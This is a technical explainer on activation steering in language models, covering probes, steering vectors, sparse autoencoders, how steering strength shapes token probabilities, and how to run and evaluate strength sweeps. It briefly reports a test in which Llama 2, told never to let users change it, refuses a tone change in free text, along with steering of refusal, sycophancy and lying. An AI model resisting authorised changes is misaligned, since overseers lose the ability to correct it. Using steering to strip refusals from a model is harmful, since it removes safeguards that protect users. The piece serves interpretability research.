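A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used probes to decide where to steer. They paired questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with true and false answers. They trained a probe for each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention component. The best probe classified 83.3% of the validation examples correctly. During generation, ITI shifts the outputs of the heads (usually 48) with the most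 accurate probes.

In Li and colleagues' comparison, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers worked better as v than a probe's weights did, even though the weights point in the direction in which the probe's estimate rises fastest. LLaMA-7B's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's weights and 42.3% with the mean difference. The researchers chose the best α for each direction separately, so a poor choice of α does not by itself explain the gap.

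One possible reason is that a classifier gives the most weight to whatever separates the two groups most cleanly. Suppose truth raises two numbers in the activation by 1 each, but the random variation in the second has three times the standard deviation of that in the first. Under standard assumptions, the best linear classifier gives the second number one ninth of the weight of the first. Adding the classifier's weights would therefore barely change the second number, while adding the mean difference would change both equally.

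Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, steer with a probe's weights, rescaled to length 1. Their method, GCAV, computes the steering strength α separately for each input. They compared two ways of selecting the probe's training examples. One labels each activation by the prompt that produced it, and the other also checks that the model's response showed the concept. When the task was to continue negative film reviews positively, the extra check raised the success rate of Llama 2 7B Chat from 50.1% to 55.7%. For toxicity, the check helped the chat model but gave mixed results on the base model, which has no chat training.

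*Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou, Phan and colleagues, describes Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), which can find a direction for a concept such as honesty without labels. The researcher puts varied texts into a template that asks how much of the concept each contains, records the language model's activation at the last token, and fits a linear model to the recorded activations. Researchers often use principal component analysis on the differences between pairs of activations, which finds the direction along which those differences vary most.

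The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so someone has to check which direction corresponds to more of the concept before using it with a positive α. The first component captures the largest source of variation, so if the texts differ more in length than in honesty, it may represent length.

All of these methods start from a concept that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations instead. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

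h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ is the feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading texts in which it is active. They can then steer the model by using dᵢ as v or by holding fᵢ at a chosen value.

Researchers at Anthropic used the second option on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. As with the sentiment neuron, holding a feature at a fixed value adds a different amount at each token. The feature's label is only an interpretation of the texts that activate it, so the feature's effect on the output needs a separate test.

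### The linear representation hypothesis

Using a fixed v relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept approximately as a direction in its activations. Moving the activations further along that direction should then strengthen the concept. Turner and colleagues add a second condition, that the direction stays roughly the same across many inputs. Otherwise, a vector computed from one set of texts would be of little use on another.

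Accurate probes support the hypothesis, but Turner and colleagues consider successful steering stronger evidence because it tests whether the direction affects the output, as with the sentiment neuron. However, a model may respond to a large artificial push along a direction that it doesn't rely on when it runs normally.

Some results suggest that a single direction is too simple a description of a concept. Li and colleagues trained a second truthfulness probe at right angles to the first, and it still performed better than chance. They concluded that truth occupies a subspace spanned by several directions. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which stronger steering had irregular or harmful effects, which challenges the idea that the representation is linear over its whole range. The evidence better fits the view that a direction is a useful approximation near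 the activations a model normally produces.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Activation steering, which is one way to apply a control value, is narrower than representation engineering, which also includes measuring a concept inside a model without changing the model. Usage varies, and Panickssery and colleagues use "representation engineering" and "activation engineering" for the same set of techniques.

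The simplest way to read a concept from an activation h is to take its dot product with the concept's vector v, h·v, which is large and positive when the two point the same way. Panickssery and colleagues compared their refusal vector with the activations at each token of a response about hacking a friend's Instagram account. The dot product was positive at the words "I cannot help" and negative at the words describing the hacking.

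Other work reads internal activations without changing them. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) uses representation engineering to look for a signal of whether generated code is correct. Subramani's later research uses internal activations to estimate whether a model's output can be trusted. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes supervised probes and principal components as the usual tools for reading activations. The ITI comparison suggests that a direction useful for detecting a concept accurately may not be the best one for changing it.

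### What one unit of α means

The effect of α depends on the length of v, the layer, and the token positions at which the program adds it. Researchers make these choices differently:

| Method | Where the program adds the vector | What one unit of α represents |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Stored keys and values of recent tokens | The size of one gradient step, subject to the normalisation setting |
| ActAdd | Residual stream at one layer, at the start of the prompt | The unscaled difference between two prompts |
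| CAA | Residual stream at one layer, at every position after the prompt | A mean difference, rescaled to the same length for every behaviour |
| ITI | Selected attention heads, for every generated token | One standard deviation of the activations along v, in each head |
| GCAV | Selected layers | One unit of distance, because v has length 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Usually the residual stream | One unit of the feature's strength |

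Suppose activations at a layer typically have length 100. If v is an unscaled difference of length 20, an α of 4 adds a vector of length 80. If v has length 1, the same α adds a vector of length 4. In ITI, an α of 4 instead shifts each of 48 heads by four standard deviations. ITI's usual α of 15 would be an extreme shift for any one head, but each head contributes only a small part of the residual stream.

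Values of α can be hard to compare even within one study of one model. For example, on GPT-2 XL, Turner and colleagues use an α of 15 at layer 6 for a vector that contrasts praise with hurt, and an α of 1 at layer 23 for one based on a conspiracy theory. *Activation Addition*, an earlier version of the paper by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, gives typical absolute values of 3 to 15, with α and the layer chosen together by trying many combinations.

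The layer matters partly because the norm of the residual stream grows as each component adds to it. Panickssery and colleagues cite evidence that this growth is roughly exponential across layers. A steering vector of fixed norm therefore has a larger relative effect on the activations in early layers than in later ones. For this reason, they let the norms of their vectors vary between layers, but they rescaled the vectors for different behaviours to have the same norm.

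They chose the best layer by comparing all the layers at α values of −1 and +1, then tried other values only at that layer. They acknowledge that another layer might have done better with an α tuned for it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they also added the vectors from layer 13 at other layers. The effect was larger at some earlier layers and dropped steeply around layer 17.

Differences in size can also confuse comparisons between vectors. Turner and colleagues tested whether the anger in their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector came from the words' embeddings or from the processing in the first 20 layers. They added the difference between the two embeddings at layer 20, with the usual α of 10, and the text became hardly any angrier. They took this as evidence that the vector's effect comes mostly from the earlier layers' processing. But they note that early activations are much shorter than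 later ones, so adding the embedding vector probably changed the activations much less than adding the original vector did.

The choice of token positions changes how often the steering vector is added. ActAdd adds it at positions in the prompt, which affects later tokens only through attention. CAA adds it again for every new token. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) builds on CAA but adds the vector at every position, including those in the user's prompt, so the model also processes the question with altered activations. Values of α are therefore not directly comparable across these studies.

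A more portable measure is the length of the push divided by the typical length of the activations, ‖αv‖/‖h‖. In the example above, the ratios are 0.8 and 0.04. The ratio accounts for the arbitrary length of v, but two pushes with the same ratio can still have different effects if they point in different directions or act at different layers.

The effect of steering also depends on where the activation starts along the steering direction. Cheng and Amo Alonso raise this objection to any method that adds a fixed amount, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises it against CAA. If one prompt starts at −3 and another at +2, adding 4 moves them to +1 and +6, so the same change may produce different behaviour. Researchers comparing two methods therefore have to measure the effect of each on the same readout, using the same prompts.

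### Steering vectors and fine-tuned weights in one formula

Many steps in a transformer multiply an input vector by a matrix of weights, W, and add a fixed vector, b, called the bias. Xu and colleagues use this to describe steering and fine-tuning in the same way. With one control value for both parts, their formula is

h′ = (W + αΔW)h + (b + αΔb)

where h is now the input to the step and h′ is its output. Fine-tuning a selected part of the model can change both W and b. LoRA, the low-rank correction used for weight blending, changes only W, with ΔW equal to the product of two much smaller matrices. A steering vector changes only the bias, so Δb is simply v.

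Li and colleagues had already used this equivalence. ITI adds the same vector at a given layer for every token, so they could store the vector in the model's bias terms and publish an edited model. The edited model needs no steering code, but its α is fixed until someone edits the biases again.

The main difference between the methods is that a change to the weights adds αΔWh, which depends on the current activation, while a steering vector always adds αv. Suppose a model has only one number per activation, with ΔW = 0.5 and α = 1. The weight change then adds 1 to the output when the input is 2 and subtracts 0.5 when the input is −1. A bias change of 0.5 adds 0.5 in both cases. Altered weights can therefore push in opposite directions in different contexts, which a fixed vector can't do. By this definition, LM-Steer is a change to the weights, since its correction depends on the context.

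This flexibility requires more numbers. For a step with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full change to the weights and bias has about 16.8 million entries. A LoRA correction of rank 8 has 65,536, and a steering vector has 4,096.

The algebra is exact, but almost any change to a step of this kind fits the formula, so the fit alone is no evidence that the methods work through the same internal mechanism. When Xu and colleagues varied α for all three kinds of change on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they found response curves with similar shapes. This result is more informative because the formula does not guarantee it.

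In their tests, the method of obtaining v also made a large difference. When Gemma was asked to choose answers associated with psychopathy, the unsteered model scored 50%. A mean-difference vector raised the score only to 53%, but a vector trained by gradient descent on example answers reached 97%, and fine-tuned weights reached 100%. On Qwen, the mean-difference vector scored 55% and the trained vector 97%. For this fairly narrow task, the mean-difference vector did poorly mostly because of its direction or length, not because steering was restricted to a bias.

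A broader task might need the flexibility of changing the weights. Xu and colleagues worked mainly on single attributes and changed one layer at a time, whereas ordinary fine-tuning often changes many layers. They also set α in advance. In PPLM and GCAV, the change to the activations varies with the text, so no single edit to the bias can reproduce it. Xu and colleagues leave such controls to future work.

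## How the probability of the target responds as the control value rises

Many controls add αM(z) to the logit of each token z, where M(z) differs between tokens but does not depend on α. In DExperts, M(z) is the difference between the expert's and the anti-expert's logits, and in LM-Steer it is c·We. A steering vector does this exactly if it is added just before the unembedding matrix, but at best approximately if it is added at an earlier layer.

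The softmax takes the exponential of every logit, so adding αM(z) to a logit multiplies that exponential by exp(αM(z)). Dividing by the new total gives the steered probability:

p(z, α) = p(z, 0) · exp(αM(z)) / Σᵧ p(y, 0) · exp(αM(y))

Here p(z, 0) is the token's probability without steering, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

If only two tokens, z and y, are possible, the total cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. The log-odds of z is then

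ln(p(z, α) / p(y, α)) = ln(p(z, 0) / p(y, 0)) + α(M(z) − M(y))

The log-odds of z against y are a straight line in α with slope M(z) − M(y), but a plot of the probability of z has an S shape. Suppose the slope is 2 and y is the only alternative to z. As α rises from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, the probability of z could go from 0.02 to 0.13, 0.53, 0.89 and 0.98. Someone who looks only at the probabilities might conclude that the control does little until it reaches a threshold.

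### Competition between tokens

With more than two tokens, the probability of a single token can rise and then fall. Suppose a review can continue with "superb", "good" or "awful", and the control favours the first two with M = 2 and M = 1, and works against the third with M = −2:

| α | "superb" | "good" | "awful" | "superb" or "good" | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.75 |
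| 1 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 1.74 |

The probability of "good" rises at first because "awful" loses nearly all of its probability. After that, almost all the probability is split between "good" and "superb". Since "superb" has a higher M, the probability of "good" then falls, even though the control is still raising its logit.

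The last column, the average of M weighted by the current probabilities, determines where the turn comes. Differentiating the formula for p(z, α) gives

dp(z, α)/dα = p(z, α) · (M(z) − average M)

A token therefore gains probability as long as its M is above the average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so the average keeps rising. The average reaches 1, the M of "good", at an α of about 0.90, where the probability of "good" peaks at 0.68. "Superb" has the highest M of the three tokens, so its M stays above the average and its probability keeps rising.

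The combined probability of the two positive words keeps rising. Its log-odds increase almost linearly, from −0.41 to 2.79, 6.18 and 9.81, in steps of 3.19, 3.39 and 3.63. The steps grow because the slope for a group of tokens is the average M inside the group minus the average M outside it, and the average inside rises as "superb" replaces "good".

### A theory for steering vectors

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that steering vectors produce this pattern in a simplified language model. The model gives each context (the text so far) its own vector h, which training can set freely, and multiplies h by a matrix W to get the logits. It has no attention, stacked layers or normalisation.

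The training data are simplified too. The vocabulary splits into separate groups of tokens, one per concept, such as lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters. All the tokens in a context come from one group. A token has the same probability after every context from its own group, and a lower probability after every other context. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

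They construct v as a difference of means, as in CAA, between contexts from the target's group and comparison contexts. Because the model is linear, adding αv to h adds α times the corresponding difference in logits. That leads to the exponential formula above, with

M(z) = average of ln p(z | context) over the target contexts − the same average over the comparison contexts

For example, a token with a probability of 0.2 after every target context and 0.02 after every comparison context has an M of ln 10, or about 2.3. Under the assumptions, M is positive for every token in the target's group and zero or negative for all the others.

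Every token's probability therefore rises to a single peak and then falls, except for tokens with the highest or lowest M. Tokens outside the target's group peak at smaller values of α than tokens inside it, so unrelated words are already becoming less likely while words for the target are still becoming more likely. Where each peak falls also depends on the context, which is a reason to choose α separately for each prompt.

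The total probability of the target's group always rises as α increases and follows an S-shaped curve. At each α, the slope of its log-odds is the average M inside the group minus the average M outside it, as in the three-word example. This slope cannot exceed the difference between the highest and lowest M in the vocabulary.

The probability of any other group goes to zero at both extremes of α, unless the group contains a token with the highest or lowest M. (According to one sentence in the paper, it returns to its unsteered value, but this contradicts the formula and its proof.) As α increases, the group's probability can rise before it falls. For example, neutral words can become more likely as negative words become less likely, until positive words displace them.

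An earlier theory by Kiho Park and colleagues predicted that the probability of unrelated concepts would stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes partly from that theory's stronger assumptions, such as that different concepts have directions at right angles to each other. They expect that in real models the probabilities of concepts nearly at right angles to v may stay constant, while those of concepts entangled with the target will change.

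Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of tokens, but some of their results still hold under these conditions. The rise and fall of a single token's probability follows from the exponential formula for any fixed values of M. The steady rise in the probability of the target's group requires only that M be positive for tokens in the group and zero or negative for all others. The linear step is more doubtful for a vector added at a middle layer of a real transformer.

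### Very large control values

In the simplified model, the logits grow without limit as α rises, so the probability of the token with the highest M approaches 1. If several tokens tie for the highest M, their combined probability approaches 1. A transformer behaves differently because it normalises the final vector to a roughly fixed size before computing the logits.

For example, suppose two prompts have final vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the steering vector is (1, 0), and a normalisation step divides each vector by its length. Without steering, the normalised vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are perpendicular. At α = 100, they are about (0.999, 0.039) and (1.000, 0.031). They are now almost identical because the difference between the original vectors, which steering leaves unchanged, is small compared with the added vector.

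Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the same happens in a transformer when the vector enters the residual stream at every position. The later layers normalise their inputs as well, so their contribution stays bounded while αv keeps growing. In the limit, the logits depend only on the normalised steering vector and the unembedding matrix, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities after every prompt.

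A real model's response curve therefore has a ceiling that the simplified model lacks. The target's probability levels off at the value that v alone produces, which can be well below 1.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The twelve targets included joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each target, another model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote 500 texts that expressed it. The comparison texts either expressed the opposite or came from the steered model, given an empty prompt.

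The researchers took the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200 and traced their probabilities across smaller values. As α increased, most of these probabilities rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout. At middle and late layers, most of the tokens were related to the target. Steering towards joy favoured words such as "happiness" and "laughter", and steering towards mathematics favoured "algebra" and "geometric". But a token that is among the most likely at α = 200 has usually become more likely at some point, so these plots do not show how the rest of the vocabulary behaves.

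M, calculated from the contexts, predicted the dominant tokens only for steering at the final layer. At middle layers, the dominant tokens were generally not those with the highest M. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a practical substitute, which is to multiply the steering vector by the unembedding matrix and check whether the target's tokens get high scores. Across five models, this measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how well different concepts could be steered.

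To estimate the probability of the whole concept, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every α, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether each completion expressed the target. These 384 completions per α are too few to measure small probabilities reliably. If the target appears in one completion in 1,000, about two in three samples of this size will not contain it. The lower end of a measured S-curve can therefore look flat while the true probability is already rising.

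Most of the curves were S-shaped, but the appendix describes the prediction as only partially verified, "more often true than false". Joy gave cleaner curves than lying, which the researchers consider a harder concept. Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. At some settings, the most likely token was a punctuation mark, and the output degenerated.

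Some irregularities came from the judge. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. The researchers traced the early rise to words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt, with examples of related words that should not count, removed most of the early rise.

The original judging prompt was deliberately lenient and accepted any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. A high concept probability in these tests therefore does not mean the text was usable.

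### Steering as a change in prior belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) derived the same S-curve from Bayes' rule, without following individual tokens, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat a model's behaviour as evidence of how strongly it "believes" that a concept, such as a certain personality, applies. The log-odds of the concept are then the sum of a prior term, which holds before any evidence, and an evidence term.

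Examples in the prompt supply the evidence. Each question answered in a certain personality makes it more likely that the next answer should match. Earlier studies found that each additional example helps less than the one before, so Bigelow and colleagues assumed that the evidence grows as a power of the number of examples, N, with an exponent below 1.

Steering changes the prior. If a linear probe can read the log-odds of a concept from the activation h as w·h plus a constant, then adding αv raises the log-odds by α(w·v). That amount is the same for every prompt, as a change in the prior would be. The complete formula is

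log-odds of the concept = aα + b + γN^(1−δ)

where b is the unsteered starting point, a is the effect of one unit of α, and γ and δ describe how the evidence builds up.

Suppose that a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5. With no examples and no steering, the log-odds is −4, a probability of about 0.02. Without steering, it takes 16 examples to raise the probability to one half, because the square root of 16 is 4, which cancels b. At α = 1 it takes 4 examples, and at α = 2 it takes none. Near the point where the probability crosses one half, a small change in either α or the number of examples N can change the behaviour abruptly.

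Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using five sets of 1,000 questions. Each set was written for one personality or outlook, such as narcissism or the belief that life has no meaning. The questions ask whether the model would say a given statement, and the answer that fits the personality or outlook is "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the other half. Each prompt contained between 0 and 128 questions already answered in character, followed by a new one, and they measured the probability that the model would give the fitting answer to the new question.

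They fitted the four constants to average probabilities at some values of α and predicted the averages at the others. The correlation between predicted and measured values averaged 0.98 across the five sets. It was also 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

The formula also worked on a sentiment task with three possible answers. The prompt contained sentences about finance with swapped labels, so that a positive sentence might be labelled "negative", and the model had to label another sentence by the same scheme. The examples and the steering towards the swapped labels combined as the formula predicted, with a correlation of 0.96, although the model needed many more examples than in the personality tests.

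These are strong results for a formula with four constants, but most of the values of α at which it was tested lay between values used in the fit, so the results mainly test interpolation. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can depart from it. Its predictions require only that α and N add separately to the log-odds, and the word "belief" adds nothing to them.

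Under the formula, changing the context changes the starting point b, which should slide the S-curve left or right without changing its height. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found roughly this when comparing ordinary chat with an agent setting, in which the model works through several turns with tools. The α at the midpoint of the curve fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent setting for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from about 2,320 to 1,434 for Gemma 3 12B. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 4.8 to 5.9. The fitted upper ends of the curves differed by no more than 0.013.

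In three of five comparisons, the lower and upper parts of the curve shifted by different amounts, so the curve also changed shape. The shift still makes it risky to compare two contexts at a single α. For Qwen 2.5 7B, steering had ten times as much effect in the agent setting as in chat at one value of α, but 0.84 times as much at another.

### Where the straight line ends

The exponential formula and the Bayesian account both predict that the log-odds of the target rise almost linearly with α when α is small. In Bigelow and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the effect was approximately linear only between −1 and 1. The probability kept rising up to an α of about 3 for three of the personality sets and about 1.5 for the other two. At much larger values it returned to chance (0.5), even with many examples in the prompt.

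The large-α limit could explain the return to chance. If the output no longer depends on the prompt, the model has the same probability, y, of answering "Yes" to every question. The matching answer is "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half, so the average probability of a matching answer is ½y + ½(1 − y), which is 0.5 for any y.

For each query, Xu and colleagues took two prewritten answers, one that expressed the concept and one that expressed its opposite, and subtracted the log-probability of the second from that of the first. They call this difference the preference log-odds. As the control value α moved away from zero, the preference log-odds typically passed through three regions: a linear region, a transitional region where the trend changed, and a convergence region where the curve flattened.

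In the convergence region, the probability flattens because the log-odds stops rising, whereas at the flat top of an S-curve the log-odds is still rising. If the log-odds stops at 0.7, a larger α will not raise the probability above 0.67.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a model's normal activations lie in a limited region, and that the later layers process activations outside it less reliably. They represent this with a factor D(α), which is close to 1 near the normal region and shrinks with distance from it:

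preference log-odds = (β + sα) · D(α) + b

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−k)

Here s is the slope of the straight part, β and b are constants for the starting point, α₀ is where D is highest, and L and k determine how fast it shrinks. The shape at large α depends on k. With s = 1, L = 16 and α₀ = 0, the term sα · D(α) takes these values:

| α | Straight line | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
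| 2 | 2 | 1.79 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.58 | 1.60 |
| 16 | 16 | 3.88 | 0.94 |

A k of 0.5 gives a plateau, and a k of 1 gives a peak followed by a decline. In both cases, the first unit of α has nearly its full effect.

The formula fitted the measured curves closely, with an R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) above 0.9 in 41 of 42 cases. But it is very flexible, with nine fitted numbers per curve because D has separate constants for positive and negative α. Xu and colleagues also fitted new numbers for the test questions instead of predicting those results. The fits show that the formula can describe the bend, but they are weak evidence for the explanation because nobody measured the distance from the normal region directly.

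Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support. They gave Llama 3.2 a series of numbers drawn from a normal distribution and found that its representations of the distribution's mean and standard deviation lay on curved surfaces. A straight push stays near a curved surface only for a short distance. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a step of 0.1 along the tangent ends 0.005 from the circle, while a step of 1 ends 0.41 from it.

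In generated text, expression of the target can fall at control values where the preference log-odds would only level off. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested α from 1 to 20 and had automated judges score how strongly each answer expressed a trait. For most traits, the scores rose, peaked at low to moderate α and then fell. A minority, mostly formatting and style traits, benefited from stronger steering. The preference log-odds compares two answers that are already well written, whereas the judges scored the model's own answers, which became steadily less coherent as α rose.

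## Running a probability sweep and reading the result

A sweep can produce a misleading curve if the researcher tunes α on the test prompts, picks a readout that doesn't measure the target, or averages over prompts that respond differently. The protocol below guards against these errors and works for any control with an adjustable α.

1. Collect prompts that resemble those the model will receive in use. Divide them into training prompts (for building the steering vector), validation prompts (for choosing the layer and α) and test prompts (for the final result).
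2. Choose a series of α values that includes zero and both signs.
3. Choose a readout and settle its details, such as the judge model's instructions.
4. Run every validation prompt at every α, with the same temperature and length limit throughout, and save each prompt's results separately.
5. Plot one curve per prompt, then the average.
6. Repeat the sweep with several random vectors of the same length as v, and with the sign of v reversed if the α values do not already cover both directions.
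7. Fix the layer and the α values, run the test prompts once, and report those results.

A sweep needs separate test prompts because it tries many settings, and some will do well by luck. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried five values of α at each of 22 layers, or 110 steered runs per behaviour. If no setting had any effect and the true success rate were 0.5, the best would still score about 0.68 on 50 questions, assuming independent errors. Hundia and colleagues therefore chose the layer and α on 50 validation questions and reported accuracy on 50 others. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, repeated this kind of selection over five random splits of their questions.

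Hundia and colleagues also found a way to shorten the search. For each layer, they measured how far apart the positive and negative training examples lie along v, relative to the spread within each group, which requires no steered runs. Testing only the three layers with the widest separation took 15 runs instead of 110 and achieved a median of 97% of the best layer's improvement on multiple-choice questions.

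No single range of α suits every vector, because the units are arbitrary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) used seven values from −1.5 to 1.5. A reasonable sweep for an unfamiliar vector starts with coarse steps, widens the range until the readout stops changing or the text breaks down, and then adds points where the curve bends.

Steering with random vectors shows how much any push of the same size would change the readout. Suppose the unsteered model gives the target answer a probability of 0.2 on a two-choice question. A push that merely disrupts the model may move this towards 0.5, which looks like successful steering. Testing negative values of α also helps to detect disruption, because it can move the readout the same way on both sides of zero, whereas a working control moves it in opposite directions.

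### The probability of chosen tokens

Measuring the probability of one or more chosen tokens takes the least compute of any readout and has no sampling error. But it covers only one position, so the result would not change if the model went on to write nonsense.

In multiple-choice tests, the chosen token is usually an answer letter, and steering may act on the letter instead of its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this with questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built CAA vectors from questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. If A now means "expected", the "expected" vector should favour A if it learned the meaning, but would still favour C if it learned the letter.

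The vectors' effect mostly followed the answer letters rather than their meanings. With the original assignment, steering raised the target answer's log-likelihood, relative to the comparison answer's, by 4.63 more than random vectors did. Under the five other assignments, the advantage of the original target letter still rose by 3.00 to 4.13, while that of the correct meaning changed by between −0.97 and 2.18. These vectors were especially likely to follow letters because each letter had the same meaning in every training question, whereas Panickssery and colleagues balanced the letters when they designed CAA. On another dataset of social judgements, the effect followed meaning more than letters. Reassigning the letters at test time shows which applies to a given vector, with little extra work.

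Even a vector that follows meaning in multiple-choice questions may not work in ordinary text. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) instructed Llama 2 7B Chat never to let users change it. They then steered it towards corrigibility and asked it to authorise a more formal tone. The model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when the question listed two options, but when they removed the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

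Gao and colleagues found similar disagreements across 918 free-text responses from two Llama 2 models. A published CAA vector for refusal had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no detectable effect on free text. A vector for sycophancy lowered the multiple-choice readout but made free text more sycophantic. A multiple-choice test can therefore overstate a control's effect on free text or fail to detect it.

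### The likelihood of fixed texts

Pres and colleagues argue that a good test should use open-ended contexts, account for the model's probabilities, allow comparison between behaviours, and include the unsteered model as a baseline. Their own readout, like Xu and colleagues' preference log-odds, uses pairs of prewritten on-target and off-target answers, but it tracks the log-likelihood of each answer separately. A successful control makes the on-target answers more likely and the off-target answers less likely.

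They focus on the least likely on-target answers and the most likely off-target ones, where the unsteered model's preference for the target is weakest. This keeps answers the model already strongly prefers from dominating the result.

In tests of Llama 2 7B Chat with 50 questions per dataset, ITI improved truthfulness. For the quarter of answers with the weakest preference, it raised the rescaled log-likelihood of true answers by 0.08 and lowered that of false answers by 0.08. CAA at α = 2 did less well. Its vector for myopia (preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones) lowered the log-likelihood of off-target answers by 0.05, but also lowered that of on-target answers by 0.02. Scoring only the off-target answers would have made this look like a success. The sycophancy vector changed the log-likelihood of each group by only about 0.01.

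These results cover only one strength per vector, so they are not a sweep, although the same readout would work at any α. The readout has no sampling noise and uses every word in an answer. However, the model did not write the answers, so the readout does not detect any loss of coherence in the model's own writing. Pres and colleagues used answers written by GPT-4 and acknowledge that these may differ from what Llama would produce.

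Probabilities can also reveal effects that a single generated answer does not show. Pres and colleagues applied the myopia vector at α = 1 and asked the model whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. It still chose to wait, but "latter", the word that led to that answer, and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another random draw could have reversed the choice. Without steering, none of the model's ten most likely words favoured the immediate option.

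### Scores of sampled text

Scoring the text the model generates comes closest to practical use. This method needs separate checks for the target and for text quality because judges sometimes mistake broken text for the target, as Hundia and colleagues noticed when steering towards hallucination. They kept a combination of layer and α only if more than 28 of its 32 responses passed a fluency check. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the judge rates each continuation once for the concept and once for quality. It scores only the continuation, so words in the prompt do not count towards the target.

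Judges also have biases. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic difference in scores between texts that differ only in features irrelevant to their meaning. One test adds a note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists length and emotional tone among the features that can affect scores. Tone is a particular concern when the target is sentiment, because a judge may rate cheerful text as better written. Quality would then appear to improve as α rises.

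A judge's bias shifts the whole curve up or down if it is the same at every α, but changes the curve's shape if it depends on the response's tone or length. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that scores can also shift with the order of the scoring rubric, so the judge's instructions should stay identical throughout a sweep. Gao and colleagues compared the median score of three judges with human scores for 180 responses and found a correlation of 0.93.

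### Sampling noise

Sampled text adds random error. If a model produces the target with probability p, and a researcher samples n independent completions, the standard error of the measured rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 32 completions at a true rate of 0.5, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.09, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.33 to 0.67. A curve measured this way can easily show a dip or bump that is only sampling noise.

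Completions of the same prompt also say little about other prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of error. With n prompts and K completions of each, the standard error of the average rate is

SE = √((V + W/K)/n)

where V is the variance of the true rates between prompts and W is the average variance between completions of one prompt. In Miller's example, the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Under these assumptions, 12 prompts with 32 completions each give a standard error of 0.086. Using 384 prompts with one completion each would reduce it to 0.026 for the same amount of text. Someone who wrongly treated all 384 completions as independent would calculate 0.026 in both cases.

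Adding prompts therefore improves an average curve more than adding completions per prompt. Curves for individual prompts still need repeated completions, unless the readout is a probability. Results from prompts that share a template or source passage are also correlated. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled after accounting for the shared passages.

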